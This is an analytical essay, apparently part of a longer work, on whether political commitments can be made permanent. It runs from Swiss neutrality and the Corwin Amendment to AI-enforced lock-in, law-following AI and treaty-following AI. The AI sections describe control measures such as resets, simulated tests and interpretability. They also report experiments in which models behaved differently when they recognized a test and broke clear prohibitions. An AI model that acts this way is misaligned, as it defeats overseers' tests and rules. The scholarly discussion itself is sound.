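In November 1815 the European powers recognized Switzerland's perpetual neutrality and guaranteed its territory. The country has since stayed out of other countries' wars and joined no military alliance, but almost everything else about its neutrality policy has changed. Switzerland joined the League of Nations in 1920 on the understanding that it would apply economic sanctions but not military ones, then gave up the economic ones in 1938. Voters rejected United Nations membership in 1986 and accepted it in 2002. In 2022 the government adopted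 the European Union's sanctions against Russia but refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

Belgium received much the same promise as Switzerland, from most of the same guarantors. In 1839 the great powers made it a "perpetually neutral" state and guaranteed that status. Germany, which had inherited Prussia's promise, invaded in August 1914 because the easiest way into France ran through Belgium. Britain went to war, citing the guarantee. After the war, Belgium gave up neutrality. Unlike Belgium, which had flat ground on the road to Paris, Switzerland had mountains, a large militia and neighbours who each preferred a neutral Switzerland to one in enemy hands.

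### Is a shorter promise more credible?

Since so many permanent promises end this way, governments might do better to promise things for a shorter time. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a fixed term can make a commitment more credible. When conditions are likely to change, a government that makes a permanent promise may come to hate the terms. If it promises the same thing for five years and then renegotiates, everyone can see that it will probably benefit from keeping the promise until then.

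Her main example is coffee. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and expected to deserve more later. The countries could not have agreed on a permanent division, so they settled on one for a limited term. New agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent to 30.8 per cent. Through this series of short agreements, the countries cooperated for more than a quarter of a century.

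Koremenos adds that a treaty may be permanent because it demands so little. She says the indefinite commitments in the convention against racial discrimination, for example, changed American behaviour less than the temporary coffee quotas did. Norway's constitutional clause survived because it was similarly vague.

Koremenos's argument is persuasive about why governments choose fixed terms, but it can count an agreement as a success whether or not members renew it. Renewal is taken to show that the cooperation was durable, and expiry that the problem was solved. Koremenos compares the end of the coffee quotas to a patient leaving hospital with a healed limb, but many coffee growers would have disagreed. The quotas collapsed in July 1989 because members could not agree on new ones, and within months the price had fallen by about half.

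Her statistical evidence also concerns how treaties are designed. It shows that governments choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain, as her theory predicts, but it does not show that they keep those agreements better.

The alliance data come closer to testing that, and they support half of the argument. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a stated term had a 168 per cent higher yearly risk of ending in renegotiation, but found no significant effect on violation. Both estimates are imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, a stated term could have lowered the yearly risk of violation by as much as about 40 per cent or raised it by as much as about 60 per cent. For renegotiation, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a sevenfold increase. The measure is also loose, because it counts any alliance whose text set conditions for ending it, as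 well as those with a fixed term.

If the risk of violation is the same either way, a five-year promise is more likely to be kept than a fifty-year one only because there is less time to break it. The 105 violations occurred over about 3,900 combined years of alliance, a rate of roughly 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, an alliance has a 13 per cent chance of ending in violation within five years and a 75 per cent chance within fifty, if nothing else ends it first. Ten five-year promises in a row would be no safer than one fifty-year promise unless renegotiating the terms each time lowers the risk, and that effect is not detectable in the data.

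Governments also don't choose a treaty's length at random. They may prefer short terms with partners they distrust, which would make fixed terms look worse than they are, or with partners they expect to keep bargaining with, which would make fixed terms look better. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effects of a treaty's design from those of the circumstances that led governments to choose it.

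Some governments have used a fixed term as a trial period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for 25 years because several countries would not give up the option permanently. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely but kept its withdrawal clause, which North Korea used in 2003. The extension also meant that countries without nuclear weapons lost leverage over the nuclear powers, which had promised in the treaty to work towards disarmament and no longer needed the other members' agreement to renew it.

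## Is it a loss when a permanent commitment fails?

In early 1861 the US Congress tried to protect slavery for ever. Seven Southern states had seceded after Abraham Lincoln's election, and the other eight slave states had not yet decided whether to follow. The Corwin Amendment would have forbidden any later amendment that gave Congress power to "abolish or interfere" with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery.

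The House rejected the Corwin Amendment on 27 February, when a vote of 123 to 71 fell short of two thirds, then passed it the next day by 133 to 65, one vote more than it needed. The Senate approved it by 24 to 12, exactly two thirds (Bryant, 2003, *Stopping Time*). In his inaugural address on 4 March, Lincoln said he had no objection to making the protection of slavery in the states "express, and irrevocable".

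Ratification required 26 of the 34 states, and the amendment fell far short. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*, Ohio and Maryland ratified it. An Illinois convention also approved it, but Congress had asked for a vote of the legislature. The longest list, in the Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017), adds Kentucky, Rhode Island and the future West Virginia, for a total of six. Ohio withdrew its approval in March 1864, according to HistoryNet.

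In January 1865 Congress proposed a different Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery except as punishment for a crime. Illinois, Rhode Island, Maryland and Ohio ratified it in the first ten days of February, according to the Maryland State Archives' *The Annotated Code of the Public Civil Laws of Maryland, 1911* (1911). That December, Georgia provided the last ratification needed.

### Would the Corwin Amendment have held?

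Senators disagreed about how permanent the amendment would be. Stephen Douglas, who led its supporters, said that once it was ratified only a unanimous vote of the states could affect slavery. William Bigler called it "nothing but a mere declaration", since a later amendment could repeal it. George Pugh noticed that it did not exempt itself from amendment. This left open a double amendment, which would first repeal the protection and then change what it had protected.

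Bryant sides with Bigler, and Roznai's theory of the amending power would support the same position. The founders of 1787 had made a new constitution outside the existing law, whereas the Congress of 1861 was only using a power that the founders had granted.

That conclusion is welcome, but it does not depend on slavery being wrong. In 1787 Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed to bar amendments affecting any state's "internal police", meaning its control over its domestic affairs. The convention voted this down. If it had passed, the original Constitution might have contained an eternity clause protecting slavery, and by Bryant's reasoning no later amendment could have removed that clause.

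The Corwin Amendment would have added little protection for slavery in peacetime, because the fifteen slave states could block any amendment until the country had sixty states, and it still has only fifty. The war ended that veto because the federal government could press defeated states to ratify abolition. But Reviews in History's *Lincoln and the Politics of Slavery* suggests that the Corwin Amendment could have weakened the Emancipation Proclamation, Lincoln's wartime order freeing slaves in rebel territory, if slaveholders had challenged the order in court.

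The Constitution's promise on the slave trade was shorter. John Rutledge of South Carolina told the convention of 1787 that he could never accept an amending power that let other states alter the articles on slaves. The delegates therefore added a proviso to Article V that protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808. No one broke it, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

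If keeping a commitment counts as success, the slave-trade proviso succeeded and the Corwin Amendment failed. But the proviso's success meant that Congress could not ban the importation of slaves for twenty years. How long a commitment lasts therefore doesn't show whether anyone should want it to last. That depends partly on whether people have any right to bind later generations.

### The case against binding successors

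In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asked "Whether one generation of men has a right to bind another". He thought not, because the earth belongs to the living and the dead have no rights over it. From mortality tables he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so most of those who had agreed to a constitution would be gone after about 19 years. Versteeg and Zackin's *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited* quotes his statement that enforcing it any longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

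Half of the world's constitutions have in fact ended by about that age, though often because of a coup or an ambitious president.

The weak point in Jefferson's argument is that people come of age every day, so a constitution that expired every 19 years would still bind millions who had never voted on it. He anticipated the reply that the living can repeal whatever they dislike, and answered that factions and corrupt representatives would often prevent them. This practical worry applies most strongly where the law forbids repeal altogether.

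Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that much of the letter was commonplace at the time. The French philosopher Condorcet, who also reasoned from mortality tables, wanted France to hold a constitutional convention at least every twenty years. Thomas Paine, the English-born revolutionary, attacked the English Parliament of 1689 for promising William and Mary the obedience of all later generations "for ever". But Paine did not want laws to expire. He thought an old law binds the living because they could repeal it and have chosen not to. That reasoning can justify an ordinary constitution, which the living can amend, but not an unamendable clause.

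Two modern arguments depend less on the rights of the dead. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about rights, including which rights there are. He argues that anyone who protects a view of rights from being changed by a vote is very sure of that view and very distrustful of everyone else's. Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. The Sirens would have taken away Ulysses' judgment, but voters who reject an old rule may have thought about it and changed their minds.

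Schwartzberg, who studied the entrenched laws of Athens, argues that democracies need to be able to change their laws because people make mistakes. Making a clause unamendable presumes that its drafters could not have been wrong. This seems the strongest of the objections, because even a clause that every citizen supported when it was adopted could be a mistake.

### The case for it

Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790 that a constitution which kept expiring would never win the loyalty that helps a government survive, and that property would lose value whenever the laws behind it were about to lapse. He also thought the dead had claims on the living because, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarizes it, those who benefit from the improvements the dead made owe a debt for them. Finally, he argued that people can consent to a constitution tacitly, by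 leaving it in place.

These are good reasons to let laws continue until someone repeals them, but much weaker reasons to forbid repeal. Silence can count as consent only if speaking up could have changed something, and a debt to a country's founders hardly requires keeping every clause they wrote.

Jon Elster came to doubt that his account of precommitment, which seems to fill the gap, applies to whole societies. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. The Corwin Amendment is an ugly example. Congress offered to bind its successors to reassure slaveholders, and four million enslaved people who had no say in it would have suffered as a result.

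The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends binding rules on different grounds. He compares them to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also make it possible to say anything at all. Voters cannot decide a question until some rule settles who may vote and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits such rules can get on with governing instead of spending its time arguing about procedure. This is a persuasive argument for having rules, but it doesn't follow that they must be unamendable, since people can hold an election under the current voting system to choose another.

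The last argument is that a minority that can never win a vote has good reason to want some questions kept away from voters. South Africa's Coloured voters had this kind of protection, and lost their right to vote when the government got around it. But entrenchment protects whichever minority has bargaining power when the drafters meet. Rutledge was also seeking protection against a majority when he spoke for slaveholders.

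### Making only revision permanent

An attractive compromise is to make permanent only what later generations need in order to change everything else, such as free elections, free speech and the right to organize an opposition. Hohnerlein defends a similar but broader view in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, arguing that entrenchment is easier to justify for democratic procedures and for rights that secure respect for individuals than for cultural traditions or economic policy. But he is discussing constitutional limits in general, and he still finds unamendable clauses in clear tension with democracy.

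The case for the compromise is that people can undo some mistakes but not others. Voters who adopt a bad tax can elect someone else to repeal it, but if they vote to abolish elections, they lose the means of correcting that decision and every later one. John Stuart Mill made the same point about a person who sells himself into slavery and so uses one free choice to give up all later ones.

The compromise gives sensible results in the historical cases. It would have ruled out the Corwin Amendment and Portugal's permanent protection of collective ownership, and it would allow a permanent ban on cancelling elections. Presidential term limits are harder to classify. They help keep elections fair where a president controls the police and broadcasters, but they also stop voters from choosing the candidate they want.

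Either the drafters or the judges must decide such cases. If the drafters write a precise list, they may lock in their own errors. If the American drafters of 1787 had made the voting rules of their day permanent, they would have excluded women and nearly all Black people in the name of self-government. If drafters write something general, they leave the choice to judges. In Hein's assessment, judges' annulments of amendments in Europe have mostly done little to protect democracy.

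People can also argue that almost anything is a condition of free revision. Voters who cannot read are at a disadvantage, so perhaps education is one, and then perhaps a minimum income. Waldron's objection applies here again, because reasonable people disagree about what democracy requires as much as they disagree about taxes.

The position can forbid one kind of change to keep change possible without contradicting itself, just as a law can ban contracts of slavery for the sake of freedom. Schwartzberg's argument is a stronger objection, because people who may be wrong about everything may also be wrong about elections. A future society might find a better way to correct its mistakes, and a permanent clause would stop it from adopting it.

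The best answer is to make the protection one-way. A clause could forbid taking the vote away from people who have it while leaving legislators free to extend the vote or change how ballots are counted. Such a clause would have allowed every extension of the vote since 1787. Some reforms take power from one group to give it to another, so some disputes would remain, but judges would have less to decide than under a clause protecting "democracy".

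### Binding less

Richard Albert, who classified unamendable clauses by their purpose, would replace them with what he calls an entrenchment simulator. It keeps the symbolic value of marking some rules as fundamental, but allows people to change them eventually. It has three parts:

- For an initial period nobody may amend the rule, so that people have time to get used to it. Albert thinks the five or ten years in some existing constitutions too short and suggests roughly a generation.
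- The constitution then ranks its provisions, with a harder procedure for each higher rank. In his example, the lowest rank needs two thirds of each chamber and of the regional legislatures. The highest needs three quarters of each, and three quarters of the voters in a referendum.
- For the protected provisions, citizens must approve a change twice. Albert's example is a supermajority of eligible citizens in two votes five years apart.

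The five-year gap is the best feature. A president near the end of his last term could not wait that long, and an election would probably come between the two votes. But the required majority may be nearly impossible to reach. If it were two thirds of all eligible citizens and turnout were 70 per cent, about 95 per cent of voters would have to say yes. The initial period is also risky because it protects bad rules as well as good ones. The slave-trade proviso was in effect an initial period of about twenty years.

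Versteeg and Zackin describe a different approach that is already widely used. They coded the 149 American state constitutions from 1776 to 2011 and compared them with national constitutions. Their revision rate is the share of years in which a state or country amended or replaced its constitution.

| | Average revision rate | Roughly one year in |
|---|---|---|
| American states | 0.35 | 3 |
| Countries | 0.21 | 5 |
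| United States (federal) | 0.07 | 14 |

Most of these constitutions are long and detailed. Colorado's, for instance, limits miners to an eight-hour day. The detail is meant to leave legislators and judges little room to decide for themselves. Since detailed rules go out of date, voters have to keep correcting them. Twelve states require a regular vote, every seven to twenty years, on whether to hold a new convention, which is close to what Jefferson and Condorcet wanted. *Constitutions Unentrenched* finds the same motive of limiting legislators' and judges' discretion in each region where drafters gave up rigid constitutions.

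So people can restrain a government without fixing anything permanently, but they have to keep watching it, because frequent revision favors whoever can win the votes. Louisiana has the highest revision rate of any state, 0.68, and its 1898 constitution took the vote from nearly all its Black citizens. Those citizens needed a rule that white voters in Louisiana could not change. The US Constitution contained one, the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting, but for decades the federal government did little to enforce it.

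Countries can also combine the two approaches by protecting a small core of the constitution and revising the rest. India has a basic structure doctrine, yet its revision rate is the same as Louisiana's. Norway and Germany have unamendable clauses and still have revision rates of 0.57 and 0.37.

### The same ways out

The escape routes that freed people from bad commitments are the ones that destroyed good ones.

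| Way out | A commitment few would want back | A commitment worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal by a later lawmaker | Ireland's established Protestant church, 1869 | Toleration of French Protestants, 1685 |
| Replacement | The Articles of Confederation, 1788 | The Central African Republic's term limit, 2023 |
| Court ruling | Bangladesh's Article 7B, 2024 | El Salvador's ban on consecutive terms, 2021 |
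| Revolt or invasion | Danish absolute monarchy, 1848 | Belgian neutrality, 1914 |

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, declared that "the Union shall be perpetual" and required every state legislature to agree to any change. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 had instructions only to revise the Articles, but it wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had approved it. Touadéra's government held a referendum on its new constitution in 2023, so a test of strict legality would wrongly favour that constitution over the American one.

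A drafter therefore cannot close these escape routes to tyrants and leave them open to reformers. Kings, presidents and parliamentary majorities used most of them, because they controlled the votes, the appointments or the army. Enslaved Americans and French Protestants had far fewer ways to change the rules that governed them. Escape routes make a commitment more likely to end, but not necessarily for a good reason.

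### What should an unsure drafter do?

Suppose a drafter thinks a rule is good with probability *p*. If it is good, keeping it is worth *G*, and if it is bad, keeping it costs *B*. Left free, later generations will wrongly abandon a good rule with probability *a* and rightly abandon a bad one with probability *b*. Making the rule permanent prevents both. It is worthwhile only if

*p* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B*

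If later generations would drop a good rule 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent of the time, and *G* and *B* are equal, the drafter should be more than 86 per cent sure that a rule is good before making it permanent. If a bad rule does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the figure rises to 92 per cent. If later generations are no better than chance at telling good rules from bad, so that *a* equals *b*, the drafter need only be just over 50 per cent sure when *G* and *B* are equal. Much of the dispute between Jefferson and Madison's heirs is about how far to trust later generations' judgment.

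The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why feeling certain is not enough. David Kilgore, the Indiana congressman who rescued the Corwin Amendment in the House, wanted its principle "engraved upon the Mountain rocks, to endure for all time". He was presumably sincere. Drafters should set *p* by how often equally confident people have been wrong. Such people have often been wrong about slavery, religion and the vote.

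The calculation gives a different result for the ability to hold elections and criticize the government. A country that loses this ability also loses the chance to correct other mistakes, so *G* is unusually large. An unsure drafter has good reason to protect it as strongly as possible, in the one-directional form. For nearly everything else, requiring a high threshold, two votes several years apart and a review on a fixed date would guard against panic without assuming the drafter is right.

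Careless drafting was also less risky in the past, because a clause that said "for ever" usually left some way out. If AI locked in a mistaken clause, there might be no way out, and *B* would have to include all the harm the clause could do for as long as the system lasted.

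## How could AI make a political commitment permanent?

Every commitment in the earlier sections relied on people to keep it going, and people die, change their minds or lose their jobs. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end that reliance. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. This would be an extreme form of AI enforcement, in which AI systems interpret a commitment, detect breaches and prevent or punish them.

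Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could use AI to pursue one goal permanently, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or honouring one particular religion. They think this is feasible if the institution can preserve a detailed statement of its goal, interpret that goal in new situations, staff itself with AI systems that faithfully pursue it, and be too strong for anyone to overthrow. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they think some versions would be catastrophes.

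### Preserving what the founders meant

Anyone can still read the treaty of 1502, but a written text doesn't record what its authors would have thought about cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors left too little behind for anyone to work out their views on the moral problems that new technologies raise. Norway's unamendable clause is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nobody can ask the assembly of 1814 what the constitution's "spirit" forbids.

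One proposed solution is to store a mind as well as a text. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has spent a long time asking the founders about difficult cases. When a dispute arises, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, explains the facts and asks for a ruling.

Computers store information as discrete digits, so copies can be exact. The simplest protection against damage is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world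 and replace any that it lost.

Storing an AI judge is easier than bringing it up to date. A judge restarted after 500 years would have to learn 500 years of history before it could rule on anything, and whoever chose its reading could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues would start many copies of the judge, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose some safe option and keep its AI systems away from the question in future. That would protect the original goal, but the institution would be making up an answer because the founders' mind had none.

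### Officials who never change sides

Rulers have always had to delegate to people who also want money, status and survival. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could replace these people, including soldiers, police and officials, with AI systems that share its goal.

This requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goal its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think lock-in needs only an easier version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. The institution could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could ban any cheaper, less careful competitor. The AI's goal would not have to match the intended one perfectly. For example, an AI system that guards a weapons ban can get borderline cases wrong as long as it stops flagrant violations.

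Even a system that starts out loyal may not stay that way. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning. If its goals sit in a separate part of the system, learning will leave them alone. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI values are similar, a new experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The institution regularly resets its AI systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
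- Copies that have learned less supervise the ones that have learned more.
- Testers put each system through simulated crises and look for disloyalty.
- Inspectors examine the system's internal computations for changed goals.
- Many copies vote on important decisions, which cancels out random drift.

Voting among copies of an AI system helps only with random errors, because the copies share the system's flaws and may all go wrong at once. Resets also have a drawback, since an official who forgets everything each evening can't manage a long project. At the extreme, the institution could forbid philosophy and then stop technological progress, so that it never faced a question its founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues think this would work for millions of years on Earth, though they hope few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions.

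They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, though they admit they cannot identify and rule out every way a system's values might change.

Later evidence weakens the case for relying on simulated crises, since a disloyal system that recognizes the simulation will pass. In *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal for AI agents that keep their governments' treaties, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) cite experiments in which AI models changed their behaviour when they recognized a test. In other experiments, models broke clear prohibitions that conflicted with what they took to be their main goal. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that no existing training method guarantees lasting obedience to a legal text. The experiments covered particular models and don't show that the problem is insoluble.

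Finnveden and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that testers at least as capable as the system could build simulations it cannot recognize as simulations, and could read its intentions directly from its computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop AI transparent enough to read in this way. The argument therefore depends heavily on that research succeeding.

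Finnveden and colleagues expect that if that research failed, people would go on building more capable AI anyway, and misaligned systems would end up ruling the world. Ordinary politics would probably not resume, and although people would avoid a permanent constitution, they would end up with something worse.

### An institution with no rival

Finally, the institution needs uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's major powers agreeing to set it up and giving it the means to defend itself. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary.

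Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of watching one person at about $10 an hour in 2022, the price of renting eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more. Doing so around the clock would have cost almost $88,000 a year, several times the world's economic output per head. The plan therefore needs much cheaper computing and a much richer world, both of which they expect AGI to bring. They also doubt that the institution would have to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

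Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be just as strong, though they think humanity is unlikely to meet one for billions of years.

The weak point is the premise of an institution without rivals. Every king, parliament and president in the historical record had a rival, and the great powers could not even keep their joint promise to Belgium. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government has been technologically possible only for a short time, so its absence so far is little guide to the future. That is fair, but it leaves the premise without any evidence in its favour. Their argument requires only that such an institution could exist if enough governments wanted it. Estimating how likely lock-in is also requires knowing how likely governments are to create one.

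### Which causes of failure would disappear?

If all four requirements held, most of the ways in which past commitments failed would no longer apply.

| Cause of failure | An earlier example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders die | Louis XIV revoked his grandfather's edict | Stored minds that do not age |
| Successors drift | Portugal gave up collective ownership | Resets and tests against the original goal |
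| Officials are disloyal | French legislators gave Pétain power in 1940 | AI officials and soldiers that share the goal |
| Information is lost | Norwegians cannot ask what "spirit" meant in 1814 | Exact copies in many places |
| Foreign powers attack | Germany invaded Belgium | The absence of any comparable power |

New technology can also disrupt political commitments. The printing press helped spread Protestantism, which brought the wars that the Edict of Nantes was meant to end. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that was already dominant could survive such disruptions, and that they would stop once nothing important was left to invent.

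Disloyalty has also protected commitments. Niger's army removed President Tandja after he had overridden the constitution's term limit. An army of AI systems loyal to him rather than to the constitution would have kept him in office.

It is also unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators who never aged would stay in power only about four years longer on average, because most dictators lose power for some other reason first.

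### A hundredfold is not enough

AI enforcement could make a political commitment last much longer without making it permanent. A yearly hazard rate of 3.6 per cent, which fits the record of national constitutions, gives a half-life of about 19 years. If AI enforcement cut that rate a hundredfold, to 0.036 per cent, the half-life would rise to about 1,900 years, far longer than any constitution has lasted. The chance of surviving a million years would still be negligible.

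| Yearly hazard | What it stands for | Half-life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | National constitutions | 19 years | Practically nil |
| 0.036% | A hundredfold improvement | 1,900 years | About 1 in 10^156 |
| 0.0001% | Natural catastrophe alone | 690,000 years | 37% |
| 0.00007% | The rate needed for an even chance | 1 million years | 50% |

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard has to be about 52,000 times lower than that of constitutions.

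The third row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilization. If that risk stayed constant, a commitment that depended on humanity's survival would probably not last a million years, even if no one ever threatened it. Finnveden and colleagues' institution would therefore have to survive disasters that humanity might not. They argue that it would, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power.

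Hazards from separate causes also roughly add together, so any cause that remains limits how long a commitment is likely to last. If AI removed the causes behind nine tenths of the hazard but did nothing about war, which made up the rest, the total would fall only tenfold, giving a half-life of about 190 years. Better enforcement alone would therefore fall far short of permanence, which helps explain why Finnveden and colleagues require dominance as well as loyal officials.

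### Getting there in stages

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in control of the police and army, or build police and military AI that obeys it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted, which MacAskill compares to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they had meant.

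He also considers lock-in without a single world power. One country could lock in a constitution within its own borders. Two countries could lock in a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's police and military AI was aligned with the treaty. If technology made defence much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely, with none of them dominant.

Some of MacAskill's mechanisms need no enforcement. Leaders might live forever, either biologically or as digital copies. They might also design the next generation, most of which he expects to be AI, to approve of the existing order, which would leave no dissidents to monitor.

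This is why MacAskill has reservations about the word "lock-in". It suggests that nobody can change things, but he also worries about rulers who could change them and never will, which is hardly different for everyone else.

The most original part of the essay addresses the problem with the hundredfold improvement. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on, so it does not have to make itself safe for a million years all at once. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

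If each stage is twice as long as the last, seventeen stages take a government past a million years. A government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage has a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all. At 90 per cent per stage, the chance is 17 per cent. Both chances are far higher than a one-time hundredfold improvement would give.

But this argument requires the yearly hazard to halve every time the stage length doubles, and nothing in the record of constitutions resembles that. On the falling-rate curve fitted to them earlier, the hazard drops by only about 9 per cent with each doubling of age. Many rulers have used one secure decade to prepare for the next, and most still fell. MacAskill would say that AI changes the odds. That is possible, but the argument then depends on what AI can do, and the doubling adds no evidence for it.

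MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that the essay does not derive from a model.

### AI that obeys the law

Legal scholars have made more modest proposals for AI enforcement, most of which do not aim at permanence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. It argues that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should follow instructions loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They would have to obey a broad range of law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law.

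In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their boss wants. A government staffed by henchmen would not have to reckon with officials who might refuse an unlawful order, as a government staffed by people does. They propose that governments verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them any public power.

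Older proposals would have translated a few fixed rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can now read statutes and judgments in ordinary language. An AI agent would find the relevant law, reason about how it applied, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. It could also defer to the courts or predict how they would rule, which would leave the courts as the guardian. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the danger that an agent too confident in its own reading could reach a very unorthodox conclusion about the law and act on it.

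Such an agent would make the current law harder to break but no harder to change. If legislators validly repealed a term limit, the agent would stop enforcing it.

The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds an existing model for this in Spanish law, which recognizes entities without legal personality. Many details remain unsettled. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss the idea, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their discussions without trying to report a consensus.

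### AI that keeps treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the same approach to promises between governments. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power stations, for example, the agent would refuse to launch one.

Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and work out the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to count as a breach, and refuse to proceed if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed. Under Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, the treaty would bind only the governments, and its text would work as a technical limit on what their agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, want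 to give the agents legal duties of their own.

One proposal is that the AI agents could interpret the treaty themselves under the Vienna Convention's rules, reading the words in their ordinary sense, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Some evidence suggests that AI can do this kind of work. In a 2025 competition for law students, AI-written briefs submitted anonymously earned average to superior marks, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. But each government would probably want its agents to prefer whichever defensible reading suited it, so agents loyal to different governments could follow the same treaty differently.

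The rules also tell interpreters to consider how governments have applied the treaty, and someone could fake evidence of that practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a network of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A similar campaign about a treaty could change how the agents interpret it, even if the text stayed the same.

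Alternatively, the treaty could set up a tribunal of human judges whose rulings the agents would follow. This seems better for any important treaty, since it gives both sides' agents the same reading and leaves people with the final say. It also allows the treaty's meaning to change, which Maas and Olasunkanmi count as an advantage because the agents aren't tied forever to a text written at one moment. But the tribunal could stray so far from what the governments intended that they leave the treaty.

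They suggest that treaty-following agents could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading AI power's promise to share the benefits of the technology with other countries. Without such agents, those countries would have little reason to believe the promise, since the leader could break it once it was far enough ahead. But the treaties could still contain ordinary clauses on amendment and withdrawal. They also assume that a government can, or at least should be able to, halt its own agents immediately. No one outside an institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe would be able to halt it in this way.

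Developers also replace AI models often, so a lasting treaty has to cover models that do not exist yet. It could require every later model to follow it, but the governments would have to keep that promise themselves. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the present agents enforce this requirement, which would take wide access to and authority over the development of their successors. They expect most governments to refuse, and they think it would be dangerous if the agents turned out to be misaligned. A government could instead certify a model and lock it against changes, but this protects the treaty only as long as the government is willing to keep using an old model.

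## Which escape routes would AI enforcement leave open?

Each of the seven ways around an unamendable clause depends on people, such as legislators who vote for a change or soldiers who don't intervene. AI enforcement would replace some of these people, but the number of routes this closes depends mostly on who can still change the AI. A state might run the AI and keep the power to retrain it. Rival governments might build one together to enforce a pact, so that none of them could alter it alone. Or nobody might be able to alter it, as in the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

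### Officials, soldiers and successors

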